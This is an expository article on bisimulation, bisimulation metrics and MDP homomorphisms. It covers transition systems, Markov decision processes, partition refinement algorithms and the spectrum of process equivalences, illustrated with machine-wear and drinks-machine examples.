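# Bisimulation, bisimulation metrics and MDP homomorphisms: when two state-based models behave alike

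## Models, states and what it means to behave alike

A state-based model represents a process as a set of situations, called states, and rules for moving between them. Such models can describe computer programs, vending machines, board games and factory equipment. Bisimulation, bisimulation metrics and MDP homomorphisms are mathematical tools for deciding when two states, or two whole models, behave alike, and for measuring how far apart they are when they do not.

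We need to compare two models of the same process when they use different states. Suppose an engineer models a machine with two states, good and worn, while a colleague uses three, separating wear on the left bearing from wear on the right. The colleague may want to know which states correspond, and whether a maintenance schedule or earnings forecast worked out with two states also applies to the model with three.

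Programmers face the question of whether two models behave alike when they store data in a less direct form to gain speed. Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, took up this question in a handwritten memo in 1970. Decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces passages from it. His example is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another text, so that replacing "o" with "bar" in "foo" gives "fbarbar". The real program works on arrays of characters, but the programmer thinks of an ideal program that works on whole strings. Milner hoped to find "a kind of homomorphism" between the two, a map that takes each state of the real program to a state of the ideal one and is compatible with the steps of both. Given a precise version of that map, proving the ideal program correct also proves the real one correct.

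### Transition systems and Markov decision processes

The simplest models here are labelled transition systems, each of which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of triples (s, a, t). A triple (s, a, t), drawn as an arrow from s to t labelled a, means that action a can happen in state s and lead to state t.

Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, models a drinks machine as states joined by labelled arrows. From the starting state, a coin leads to a state in which the customer can press tea or coffee. Pressing tea leads to a state whose only arrow is "collect tea", pressing coffee leads to one whose only arrow is "collect coffee", and both of these arrows return to the start. The model omits the machine's colour because it doesn't affect how anyone can interact with the machine. In such a model, two arrows with the same action may leave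 the same state, and the model doesn't specify which one the system takes.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds probabilities and rewards to a transition system. It consists of states, actions, the probability P(t | s, a) of reaching state t after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward received one step later is worth γ times as much. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent choosing the actions can see which state it is in; models with hidden states drop that assumption.

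A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π, and it satisfies

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_t P(t | s, π(s)) V^π(t).

In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

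V∗(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_t P(t | s, a) V∗(t) ].

The engineer's two-state machine makes a convenient example, with γ = 1/2 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 15 | good or worn, probability 1/2 each |
| good | repair | 0 | good |
| worn | run | 3 | worn |
| worn | repair | 0 | good |

Under the policy that always runs the machine, a worn machine stays worn, so V(worn) = 3 + ½V(worn), which gives 6. For the good state, V(good) = 15 + ½(½V(good) + ½·6), which gives 22. If the policy instead repairs the machine when it is worn, the equations become V(worn) = ½V(good) and V(good) = 15 + ¼V(good) + ¼V(worn), which give V(good) = 24 and V(worn) = 12. These values also satisfy the Bellman equation, because running a worn machine would be worth 3 + ½·12 = 9, less than the 12 from repairing it, and repairing a good machine would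 be worth ½·24 = 12, less than the 24 from running it. So V∗(good) = 24 and V∗(worn) = 12, and the optimal policy is to run a good machine and repair a worn one.

When there are many states, trying every policy is impractical. A standard alternative is value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to all of them. Here the values of (good, worn) go from (0, 0) to (15, 3), then (19.5, 7.5), then (21.75, 9.75). After the first of these sweeps both errors are 9, and every further sweep halves them. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is why the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

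### Relations, quotients and pseudometrics

A correspondence between the states of two models can be a function or a relation. A function assigns each state of one model exactly one partner in the other. A relation is any set of pairs, so a state may have several partners or none. Sangiorgi's smallest example shows why the difference matters. It has two systems that both alternate forever between an action a and an action b. In the first, P1 goes to P2 by a, and P2 returns to P1 by b. In the second, Q1 goes to Q2 by a, Q2 goes to Q3 by b, and Q3 goes back to Q2 by a. The right matching pairs P1 with both Q1 and Q3, and P2 with Q2. This matching is a function from the Q-states to the P-states, but not from the P-states to the Q-states, because P1 has two partners.

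An equivalence relation on a set pairs every element with itself, pairs t with s whenever it pairs s with t, and pairs s with u whenever it pairs s with t and t with u. It divides the set into blocks of mutually equivalent elements. Merging each block into a single state gives a smaller model, called the quotient. The quotient of a transition system usually has an arrow with action a from block B to block C whenever some state in B has an arrow with action a to some state in C.

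That rule does not guarantee a sensible result. If we merge the two states of the drinks machine where tea and coffee stand ready, the merged state in the quotient has both a "collect tea" arrow and a "collect coffee" arrow. A customer who pressed tea could then collect coffee, which the original machine never allows.

The difficulty shows up sooner for MDPs, because the quotient needs a single number for each transition. The work of Thomas Dean and Robert Givan brought bisimulation into planning. Their *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) defines the probability of moving from block B to block C under action a as the sum of P(t | s, a) over all t in C, where s is any state of B. This works only if every state of B gives the same sum. In the colleague's three-state model, running a good machine leaves it good with probability 1/2, wears the left bearing with probability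 1/4 and wears the right with probability 1/4. Running a worn machine earns 3 and leaves it as it is, and a repair always works. Merging the two worn states gives a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for moving from good to worn, and the result is the engineer's two-state model. If a repair of the right bearing worked only half the time, the merged state would have no single probability of returning to good.

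Dean and Givan showed that when all blocks agree in this way and all states in a block have the same rewards, an exact solution of the reduced MDP gives an exact solution of the original. The colleague can therefore use the engineer's results to conclude that both worn states have value 12 and that the right action in each is to repair.

Exact agreement is fragile, though. Let the right bearing's repair succeed 999 times in 1,000 and the merger is no longer legitimate, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in practice. Panangaden (2023), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation Metrics and Their Applications to Representation Learning*, gives this as the reason for replacing equivalence by distance when probabilities are involved. The appropriate kind of distance is a pseudometric: a function d that gives each pair of states a number, zero or more, such that

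- d(s, s) = 0,
- d(s, t) = d(t, s), and
- d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u).

Unlike an ordinary metric, a pseudometric d allows distinct states to be at distance zero. This is useful here because distinct states may behave in exactly the same way. Being at distance zero is always an equivalence relation, and d induces a metric on its equivalence classes.

The difference in optimal value, d(s, t) = |V∗(s) − V∗(t)|, is a pseudometric. In the three-state model, it puts the two worn states at distance 0 from each other and the good state at distance 12 from each. But it is a poor measure of behaviour, because states with little in common can have the same value. For example, a state that gives a reward of 12 once and nothing afterwards has value 12, so it is at distance 0 from the worn states. Bisimulation metrics compare immediate rewards and next states instead of total value alone.

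### Isomorphism is too strict

Isomorphism is the strictest sense in which two models can be the same. An isomorphism pairs the states of two models one to one, leaving none out, so that s has an a-arrow to t exactly when the partner of s has an a-arrow to the partner of t. For MDPs, it must also preserve rewards and probabilities. Isomorphic models differ only in the names of their states.

Two systems can behave alike without being isomorphic. For example, suppose a system has one state and one arrow, an action a that leads back to the same state. Its unrolling has the states 0, 1, 2, and so on, with an a-arrow from each number to the next. The two systems are not isomorphic, because one has a single state and the other has infinitely many. But an observer who sees only the actions sees a, a, a, … in both cases, and at every point the two systems can do exactly the same things.

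The map that sends every number to the loop's one state respects all the arrows. No map from the loop to the numbers does, because the loop's arrow returns to where it started and no number has an arrow to itself. The relation that pairs the loop's state with every number respects the arrows in both directions.

A homomorphism in the basic sense, a function that carries every arrow of the source to an arrow of the target, is too weak to ensure that two models behave alike. If we add a second arrow to the loop, with an action b, the unrolling still maps into it arrow for arrow, although b can happen in the target and never happens in the source. MDP homomorphisms are stricter, since they also fix rewards and transition probabilities. According to Sangiorgi (2011), *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, the search for notions between homomorphism and isomorphism led to the discovery of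 bisimulation, which requires paired states to match each other's moves in both directions.

Every reward on the loop has a counterpart on the unrolling, but most rewards on the unrolling have none on the loop. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1 at every step gives the value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 at the loop's state and at every state of the unrolling. Now suppose the unrolling gives a reward of 1 only on the step out of state 3. State 0 then has the value 1/8, state 3 the value 1, and every later state the value 0. The loop has one state and one action, so it must give the same reward at every step, and no such reward reproduces these values. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when someone wants to carry a reward or utility function between models of the world.

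### Two origins

Around 1980, computer scientists lacked a good account of when two concurrent programs, programs that run side by side and interact, are the same. Comparing inputs and outputs is not enough, as an example from Sangiorgi shows. The program X := 2 and the two-step program X := 1; X := X + 1 both leave X at 2 when they run alone. But if another program sets X to 2 between the two steps, the two-step program leaves X at 3. Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971) had already sorted sequential programs into equivalence classes, each approximating the algorithm that its members express. His book *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* followed in 1980, and then a 1981 paper by David Park, who generally gets the credit for bisimulation. Both men knew an older idea from automata theory, Ginzburg's notion of one automaton "covering" another, according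 to *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022). Researchers in modal logic and set theory arrived at bisimulation independently, according to Sangiorgi's *On the origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2009).

In the 1990s, the size of planning models was a problem. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe more than a million states, and the standard algorithms for MDPs work through the states one at a time. Many planning algorithms reasoned about groups of states that behave identically, but they had to work out the groups repeatedly during planning. Dean and Givan proposed finding the groups once, beforehand, and then solving the smaller model by ordinary methods. Their algorithm adapts earlier ones for minimising automata, which the theory of concurrent programs also draws on.

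### What a notion preserves and what it requires

Researchers have since proposed many equivalences, distances and maps, often with similar names. They differ in what they preserve, such as rewards, values, optimal policies or the truth of a specification, and in what someone must supply before applying them.

Isomorphism preserves everything except the names of states. Applying it requires two complete models whose actions already correspond, so if the engineer calls an action "repair" and the colleague calls it "service", somebody must first match the two. Merging the worn states preserves rewards and optimal values but loses information about which bearing is worn. Merging them requires the transition probabilities and a reward function, and the reward function determines which states count as different from the outset. If the reward included a bonus for running on a worn left bearing,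 the same merger would be wrong.

Matching the loop with its unrolling preserves which actions can happen at each point but not how many steps have been taken. The match also depends on the choice to give the states no labels. A label is anything an equivalence requires matched states to share immediately, such as a reward or an observation. If each state of the unrolling were labelled with its number, no two of them would behave alike and none would match the loop, even though the transitions would be the same.

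## Bisimulation of transition systems

Bisimulation formalizes the two-way matching between the one-state loop and its unrolling. It builds on simulation, a one-way notion that goes back to Milner's 1971 paper.

Let R be a relation on the states of a labelled transition system. R is a simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R and every arrow from s to s′ labelled a, there is an arrow labelled a from t to some t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R. If a simulation contains (s, t), we say that t simulates s, since t can match any action s takes and continue to do so from the states they reach.

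R is a bisimulation if matching works in both directions. For every pair (s, t) in R and every action a,

- if s has an a-arrow to s′, then t has an a-arrow to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R, and
- if t has an a-arrow to t′, then s has an a-arrow to some s′ with (s′, t′) in R.

Two states are bisimilar, written s ∼ t, if some bisimulation contains the pair (s, t). A single relation has to satisfy both conditions. Two states can simulate each other through two different relations without being bisimilar, so mutual simulation is a weaker equivalence.

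### The largest bisimulation

A system usually has many bisimulations. The empty relation is one, since it has no pairs to check. The relation that pairs every state with itself is another. Larsen, Schilling and Srba point out in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods* that a bisimulation need be neither reflexive nor transitive. For example, the relation that pairs the loop with every number of its unrolling pairs no state with itself.

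The union of any collection of bisimulations is again a bisimulation. If (s, t) is in the union, it belongs to some bisimulation R in the collection. Each arrow from s or t then has a matching arrow from the other state, and the resulting pair is in R and therefore in the union. The union of all bisimulations is thus the largest bisimulation, called bisimilarity. It is an equivalence relation because pairing each state with itself gives a bisimulation, reversing the pairs of a bisimulation gives another, and chaining two bisimulations (pairing s with u whenever the first pairs s with some t and the second pairs t with u) gives a third.

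Bisimilarity is also the greatest fixed point of a function F on relations. For any relation R, let F(R) be the set of pairs (s, t) whose arrows can match each other with targets related by R. A bisimulation is then a relation with R ⊆ F(R). Enlarging R never breaks a match, so R ⊆ S implies F(R) ⊆ F(S). Since ∼ is a bisimulation, ∼ ⊆ F(∼). Applying F to both sides gives F(∼) ⊆ F(F(∼)), so F(∼) is also a bisimulation. Since ∼ is the largest bisimulation, F(∼) ⊆ ∼, and hence F(∼) = ∼. Any other fixed point of F is also a bisimulation, so it is contained in ∼.

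The least fixed point would be useless for this purpose. To build it, we start from the empty relation and add only pairs that earlier pairs justify. The first step adds the pairs in which neither state has any arrows, the second adds pairs whose arrows lead to those, and so on. The state with the loop is never added, even paired with itself, because its only arrow leads back to that same pair. To build the greatest fixed point, we start from all pairs and remove only those that are ruled out.

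Milner's first definition came close to this. In *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* he took the limit of a sequence of finer and finer equivalences. According to Milner's account in Alcatel-Lucent's *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011), Park was reading the book while staying at Milner's house, and came down to breakfast objecting that "this isn't a maximal fixed point". The problem appears when a state has infinitely many arrows. Milner's stages compared whole sequences of actions, but the same kind of problem occurs with single steps if we start with all pairs of states and apply F repeatedly. Suppose that for every number n, s has an a-arrow to a chain that allows exactly n more a-steps, and that t has the same arrows plus one to the loop. After k applications s and t are still paired, because a chain of k steps is still paired with the loop. They therefore remain paired in the limit, but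 they are not bisimilar, since every chain ends and the loop does not.

Park's version also supplies a proof method called coinduction. To show that two states are bisimilar, it is enough to find one bisimulation that contains the pair, because the largest bisimulation contains every other. For the loop and its unrolling, the set of all pairs (loop, n) is a bisimulation, because from each pair both sides can only do a, which leads to (loop, n + 1), another pair in the set. This completes the proof, even though there are infinitely many states. Induction would not work here because the process never stops, so there is no final state to serve as the base case.

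### Two separate systems

To compare two systems, we can treat them as one system with no arrows between the two parts. The definition then applies unchanged, provided both use the same names for their actions. If each system has a start state, the systems are bisimilar when their start states are. Every state reachable from one start state then has a bisimilar partner in the other system, because the other system can match the path to that state arrow by arrow. Unreachable states may have no partner, but this doesn't affect whether the systems are bisimilar.

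Park's original definition, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, was already of this kind. He considers two finite automata M and M′, which are transition systems with a start state and some accepting states. His relation R must pair the two start states, pair accepting states of M only with accepting states of M′, and let M′ match every transition of M. If the reversed relation satisfies the same conditions from M′ to M, the automata bisimulate each other. Park's wording for the one-way notion is the reverse of today's, because he writes that M simulates M′ when M′ can match M.

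He also proved that if M′ can match M and N′ can match N, then M′ and N′ running side by side can match M and N running side by side, under a fair schedule that never leaves either component waiting forever. This result matters to people who build programs from parts.

### The game and the drinks machines

Bisimilarity can also be described as a game between an attacker, who tries to show that two states s and t differ, and a defender, who tries to show that they don't. One token starts on s and another on t. In each round the attacker chooses either token and moves it along an arrow, and the defender must move the other token along an arrow with the same action. A player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins if play goes on forever. If the attacker has to move the same token in every round, the game describes simulation instead.

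A defender who knows a bisimulation containing (s, t) can always answer by keeping the tokens on a pair in that bisimulation, and so never loses. Conversely, the pairs from which the defender can always win form a bisimulation. The lecture slides of Noll and Thiemann (2025) include a theorem that the attacker has a winning strategy whenever two states are not bisimilar, so one player can always force a win.

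Two drinks machines illustrate the game. Each serves one drink and then stops. Machine A takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Machine B selects either tea or coffee as it takes the coin, and then offers only that drink.

| State | Arrows |
|---|---|
| A0 (start) | coin to A1 |
| A1 (both drinks on offer) | tea to A2, coffee to A2 |
| A2 (finished) | none |
| B0 (start) | coin to B1, coin to B2 |
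| B1 (only tea on offer) | tea to B3 |
| B2 (only coffee on offer) | coffee to B3 |
| B3 (finished) | none |

The possible action sequences from A0 are the empty sequence; coin; coin, tea; and coin, coffee. B0 has the same sequences, so A0 and B0 are trace equivalent.

The attacker still wins from (A0, B0). She moves the token on A0 to A1 with the action coin, and the defender must answer by moving from B0 to B1 or B2. If he goes to B1, she plays coffee from A1 in the second round, and he can't answer because B1 has no coffee arrow. If he goes to B2, she plays tea, and he can't answer because B2 has no tea arrow.

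If she may move only B's token, he wins, because he can answer B0 with A0, B1 or B2 with A1, and B3 with A2. Machine A therefore simulates machine B, but B does not simulate A.

Moller, Smolka and Srba (2004), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bisimulation, Redux*, play the game on two automata of the same shape and explain why the difference matters for processes that interact. A customer who wants coffee can always get it from machine A. At machine B she may pay and then find that only tea is available, so neither she nor the machine can proceed. A list of possible sequences doesn't show this difference, because both machines allow coffee after a coin.

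A machine can be equivalent to A even if inserting a coin can lead to more than one state. Suppose machine C also has two coin arrows, from C0 to C1 and from C0 to C2, but offers both drinks in C1 and in C2 and finishes in C3. Then the pairs (A0, C0), (A1, C1), (A1, C2) and (A2, C3) form a bisimulation, so no customer can tell A from C.

### Partition refinement

The game is a good way to argue about one pair of states. Partition refinement is the standard method for finding all bisimilar pairs of a finite system at once. It starts with all states in one block and splits blocks until no block can be split further. It separates two states when one has an a-arrow into some block and the other has none into that block.

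In the first round all states are in one block, so the test depends only on which actions each state enables. It gives the following results for the seven states of machines A and B.

| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| start | {A0, A1, A2, B0, B1, B2, B3} |
| 1 | {A0, B0}, {A1}, {B1}, {B2}, {A2, B3} |
| 2 | {A0}, {B0}, {A1}, {B1}, {B2}, {A2, B3} |
| 3 | no change |

Both start states enable only coin, so the first round keeps them in the same block. The second round separates them because the coin arrow of A0 leads into the block {A1}, while those of B0 lead into {B1} and {B2}. Only the finished states still share a block, so the quotient has six states.

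The method never separates bisimilar states. As long as every pair of bisimilar states shares a block, their matching arrows lead into the same blocks, so the next split keeps them together. When the splitting stops, states in the same block can match each other's arrows with arrows into the same blocks, so being in the same block is a bisimulation. The final blocks are therefore exactly the classes of bisimilar states. Two states are separated in round k if the attacker needs k rounds to win the game starting from them.

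If states carry labels, such as rewards, the method starts with one block per label. When every state enables every action and each action has exactly one outcome, only labels can distinguish states. Without them, the first test splits nothing and all states are bisimilar.

### What it costs

For a system with n states and m arrows, going through all the arrows in every round takes time proportional to n times m in the worst case. A chain of n states with a single action reaches this worst case, because each round separates only one more state, starting from the end. Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka's algorithm has this O(nm) bound. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced it to O(m log n) in 1987. For a million states and ten million arrows, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from ten trillion steps to about 200 million.

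The saving comes from an idea in John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm for minimising automata. When a block splits, its largest part stays in place and only the smaller parts move. A state that moves lands in a block at most half the size of its old one, so in a system with n states it can move at most log₂ n times, or about 20 times for a million states. Nondeterminism makes this harder because a state may have arrows into both the part that moved and the part that stayed. Paige and Tarjan handle this by storing the number of arrows from each state into each block. Subtracting a state's count for the smaller part from its count for the old block gives its count for the larger part, so the algorithm doesn't have to visit the larger part.

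Valmari later gave an algorithm that keeps the O(m log n) running time of Paige and Tarjan's algorithm even when the number of different actions is not fixed in advance. *Computing markings for fuzzy minimax nets over the Gödel structure* (2026) still lists Paige and Tarjan's algorithm among the notable results, and describes a related algorithm for graphs whose arrows carry degrees of strength.

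There is also evidence that partition refinement cannot do better. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) proved a lower bound for a related problem on graphs and carried it over to bisimilarity. In *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022) counted only the states that have to move to new blocks, leaving out the largest part of each split, which stays in place. They constructed systems on which every order of splitting takes at least on the order of (m + n) log n steps. These systems need only two actions, each with one outcome in every state.

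Their bound applies to algorithms that split blocks, and for one special case a different technique is faster. If there is only one action and it has one outcome in each state, every path ends up in a cycle. Paige, Tarjan and Robert Bonic read off the labels around each cycle and look for the shortest repeating pattern. If the labels on a cycle of six states are A, N, A, A, N, A, the pattern repeats after three, and states three places apart are bisimilar. They then classify the remaining states by working backwards from the cycles, and the whole computation takes linear time. To test whether such a shortcut could help in general, Groote and colleagues gave partition refinement the correct classes for the counterparts of these cycles, without counting the work of finding them. With two actions, the lower bound stayed the same. This strongly suggests that such a shortcut doesn't help in general,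 though it doesn't exclude a faster algorithm of an entirely different kind.

Using many processors in parallel reduces the time further. *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021) reports an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of actions, and a graphics processor implementation that achieves this. The best earlier parallel algorithm took O(n log n) time on fewer processors. Groote and colleagues showed that no parallel algorithm based on splitting blocks can run faster than linear time.

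Deciding bisimilarity takes little computation for an equivalence this fine. Deciding whether two states have the same traces is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Moller and colleagues recall that trace equivalence is the first stage in Milner's original sequence of equivalences, and that Kanellakis and Smolka proved each later stage PSPACE-complete too. Yet bisimilarity, the limit of the sequence on a finite system, can be decided in polynomial time.

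Partition refinement needs a finite list of states, but some systems have infinitely many. Suppose states are strings of symbols, with rules that rewrite the first symbol. A can do a and become AB, or do c and disappear, and B can do b and disappear. Starting from A, the system does any number of a's, then c, then as many b's as there were a's. Merging bisimilar states still leaves infinitely many, because a string of n B's allows exactly n more steps, so no two of these strings are bisimilar. No program can always decide whether two systems of this type produce the same complete sequences, but bisimilarity is decidable for them. Deciding it takes only polynomial time when every state has some way to finish, as in the example. For Petri nets, a common model of parallel processes, Larsen and colleagues report that even bisimilarity is undecidable.

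## Weaker equivalences, from traces to simulation

Bisimilarity is one of many ways to say that two processes behave alike. Most of the others are coarser, meaning they treat more processes as equal. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) orders eleven such equivalences. At the linear-time end only the sequences of actions count, while at the branching-time end it also matters when a process makes its choices. Van Glabbeek's longer *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* distinguishes fifteen and explains most of them through experiments on a black box. The box displays the action the process is carrying out, and the observer has a different set of controls for each equivalence. Two processes are equivalent if they allow the same observations.

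In the usual notation, a.b is the process that does a, then b, then stops. The process p + q can take any first step that p or q can take, and then continues as that process would after that step. The four pairs below together distinguish six of the main equivalences.

| Pair | Traces | Completed traces | Failures | Simulation | Ready simulation | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.b + a and a.b | same | differ | differ | same | differ | differ |
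| a.b + a.(b + c) and a.(b + c) | same | same | differ | same | differ | differ |
| a.b.c + a.b.d and a.(b.c + b.d) | same | same | same | differ | differ | differ |
| a.b.c + a.(b.c + b.d) and a.(b.c + b.d) | same | same | same | same | same | differ |

### From traces to failures

The weakest observer writes down the actions in the order the display shows them. This record is a trace, and two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same traces. The display keeps showing the last action after a process stops, so the observer can't tell whether the process has stopped or is still busy. For example, a.b + a and a.b are trace equivalent because the traces of both are the empty trace, a, and a.b.

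If the display goes blank when the process stops, the observer can also record complete traces, those that can lead to a state with no outgoing arrows. Two processes are completed trace equivalent if they have the same traces and the same complete traces. The processes a.b and a.b + a are not, because only a.b + a has the complete trace a. It can stop after a without doing b, which a.b never does.

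A stronger observer can block or free each action with a switch, and the process can only perform free actions. If the process stalls after a sequence σ while the actions in a set X are free, the observer records the failure pair (σ, X). Formally, (σ, X) is a failure pair of p if p can perform σ and reach a state that enables no action in X. Two processes are failures equivalent if they have the same failure pairs. This implies completed trace equivalence, because σ is a trace exactly when (σ, ∅) is a failure pair, and a complete trace exactly when (σ, X) is a failure pair with X the set of all actions. The processes a.b + a.(b + c) and a.(b + c) have the same complete traces, but only the first can refuse c after a, which gives it the failure pair (a, {c}). The two drinks machines differ in the same way, since only one of them can refuse coffee after a coin.

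Lamps that show which actions are available give a little more information. A ready pair (σ, X) records that after σ the process can be in a state that enables exactly the actions in X. Two processes are ready equivalent if they have the same ready pairs. Ready equivalence distinguishes a.b + a.c from a.b + a.c + a.(b + c), because only the second process can reach a state after a that offers both b and c. The two processes have the same failure pairs, since the state offering only b can refuse everything that the state offering both can refuse.

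The observer may also be allowed to change the switches after a stall and carry on. This gives failure trace equivalence, or ready trace equivalence if there are lamps as well. For example, a.(b + c.d) + a.(e + c.f) and a.(b + c.f) + a.(e + c.d) have the same ready pairs, but this observer can distinguish them. If the observer frees only b after a, sees the process stall, and then frees everything except e, the process does c. After that, the first process can only do f and the second only d.

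### Copying the process

Mutual simulation is also called simulation equivalence. To test it, the observer reads the display and can also copy the process in its current state, as often as she likes, and experiment on each copy separately. On a.(b.c + b.d) she can let a happen, make two copies, and see b and c on one and b and d on the other. On a.b.c + a.b.d the choice between c and d is made at a, so copies made after a can never show both. Failures equivalence does not distinguish the two processes because both offer only b after a, and then either only c or only d.

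Simulation equivalence misses other differences, such as whether a process can stop after a given action. The process a.b simulates a.b + a, because a state that has stopped has no moves to match, and a.b + a simulates a.b by using its left-hand branch. But only a.b + a can stop after a. Simulation equivalence is therefore neither coarser nor finer than failures equivalence.

A ready simulation is a simulation in which paired states enable the same actions. Two processes are ready simulation equivalent if there is a ready simulation in each direction between them. The definition is still used, for example in *When Are Prime Formulae Characteristic?* (2024), which also defines a stricter version, trace simulation, in which paired states must have the same traces.

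Ready simulation equivalence and trace simulation equivalence are both weaker than bisimilarity. The processes a.b.c + a.(b.c + b.d) and a.(b.c + b.d) are ready simulation equivalent but not bisimilar. In the bisimulation game, the attacker moves the first process to b.c, and the defender has to move the second to b.c + b.d. The attacker then switches to the second process and plays b to the state that offers d. The defender can only answer with a state that offers c, and loses when the attacker plays d. The ready simulation game doesn't allow this switch. Trace simulation separates this pair, because b.c and b.c + b.d have different traces, but it doesn't separate a.b.c + a.(b.c + b) from a.(b.c + b), which aren't bisimilar either.

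### Systems without nondeterminism

A system is deterministic if no state has two arrows with the same action. For such systems all these equivalences coincide, as Park first observed. Bisimilarity implies all the others, and each of them implies trace equivalence, so we only need to show that trace equivalent states are bisimilar.

Suppose p and q are deterministic and have the same traces, and p has an a-arrow to p′. Then a is a trace of q, so q has exactly one a-arrow, to some q′. Since no other a-arrow leaves p, the traces of p′ are exactly the sequences that follow an initial a in the traces of p. The same holds for q′ and q, so p′ and q′ have the same traces. The same argument works from q to p, so the relation "has the same traces" is a bisimulation.

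The choice of equivalence therefore matters only where one action can lead to several states. If only one of the two systems is deterministic, equal traces do not guarantee bisimilarity, as a.b + a and a.b show, but equal failures do. Van Glabbeek proves that even comparing traces and refusals of a single action at a time is enough. So an engineer with a deterministic specification can show that an implementation is bisimilar to it by checking that the two have the same failures.

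### What the equivalences cost

Coarser equivalences are not always easier to decide. Kanellakis and Smolka proved that failures equivalence is PSPACE-complete, like trace equivalence. Simulation and ready simulation, like bisimilarity, take only polynomial time, because an algorithm can start with all pairs of states and repeatedly delete those that violate the definition.

Trace equivalence is harder to check because the same trace can lead to different states, so the usual method tracks the set of all states that a sequence can reach. For example, a system could have states 0 to 20 and a final state. State 0 has an a-loop, a b-loop and another a-arrow to state 1. Each state from 1 to 19 has an a-arrow and a b-arrow to the next state, and state 20 has a c-arrow to the final state. Then c can happen exactly when the twentieth most recent action was a. A deterministic system with the same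 traces needs a different state for each possible pattern of a's and b's in the last 20 actions. That is at least 2²⁰ states, more than a million, while the original has 22.

According to van Glabbeek, who credits Valmari with making the point forcefully, this doesn't count against trace equivalence. Bisimilar states have the same traces, so we can always run the fast bisimilarity test first. The hard cases are all among pairs that aren't bisimilar, and for those the test doesn't determine whether the traces agree.

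### Internal steps

So far every step has been visible. Real systems also take internal steps, such as copying a value in memory, and process theorists label them all τ (tau). The notation s ⇒ t means that a path of zero or more τ-arrows leads from s to t.

Weak bisimulation relaxes the matching condition. If s has an a-arrow to s′, for a visible action a, then t can match it with a path t ⇒ u, an a-arrow from u to v, and v ⇒ t′. If s has a τ-arrow to s′, then t can match it with t ⇒ t′, which includes not moving. In both cases s′ and t′ must be paired, and the same conditions hold with s and t exchanged. For example, τ.a and a are weakly bisimilar, but τ.a + b and a + b are not, because the τ-step in τ.a + b removes the option of doing b.

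Branching bisimulation is stricter about intermediate states. If s has an arrow to s′ labelled a (visible or τ), then either a is τ and s′ is paired with t, or there is a path t ⇒ u and an a-arrow from u to t′, with u paired with s and t′ paired with s′. Again this must hold in both directions. The processes a.(τ.b + c) + a.b and a.(τ.b + c) are weakly bisimilar, since the second can match the first's extra a-arrow by doing a and then τ. They are not branching bisimilar, because the state the second process reaches after a can still do c, so it cannot be paired with b.

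Stutter bisimulation applies the same idea to systems with labels on their states. Paired states must have the same label. If s and t are paired and s has an arrow to a state s′ that is not paired with t, then some path from t must stay in states paired with s until it reaches a state paired with s′. The same must hold with s and t exchanged.

Stutter bisimulation is needed when two models divide time differently. Suppose one model of a factory alternates between a "running" state and a "stopped" state, with one step per shift. Another has one step per hour and cycles through eight states labelled "running" and then eight labelled "stopped". The models aren't bisimilar, because only in the hourly model can a "running" state be followed by another "running" state. Pairing each state of the shift model with the eight hourly states that share its label shows that they are stutter bisimilar.

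A stutter bisimulation ignores the number of steps, so it can pair states whose values differ. If the factory earns a reward for stopping, it collects the reward at once from the last running hour, but seven steps later from the first, discounted by γ⁷. Both hours are still paired with the same state of the shift model. A stutter bisimulation can also miss a failure to make progress. If the eighth running state had a loop to itself, the factory might never stop, but the two models would still be stutter bisimilar. A version called divergent stutter bisimulation rules this out.

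### Which equivalence is right?

The case against bisimilarity is that it separates processes that no observer could tell apart. To test for bisimilarity, an observer has to know that she has seen every possible outcome of an action. Milner supposed that when several arrows have the same action, the weather decides which one a process takes. He also supposed that there are finitely many kinds of weather and that we can control which one we get, so we could see every outcome by repeating an experiment in each. He noted that this limits how many arrows with the same action a state can have. Larsen and Skou instead gave every arrow a probability, so that repeating an experiment often enough almost certainly reveals all the outcomes.

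Bard Bloom, Sorin Istrail and Albert Meyer objected that such powers are unrealistic, and that an observer who had them could distinguish even some bisimilar processes. For instance, by estimating probabilities she could distinguish a machine that gives tea nine times in ten from one that gives it one time in ten, although the two are bisimilar as transition systems. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer proposed ready simulation as the limit of what is observable. For finitely branching processes, it is the coarsest equivalence that implies equal traces and is a congruence for a large class of ways to combine processes. An equivalence is a congruence if replacing a part of a system with an equivalent part gives an equivalent system.

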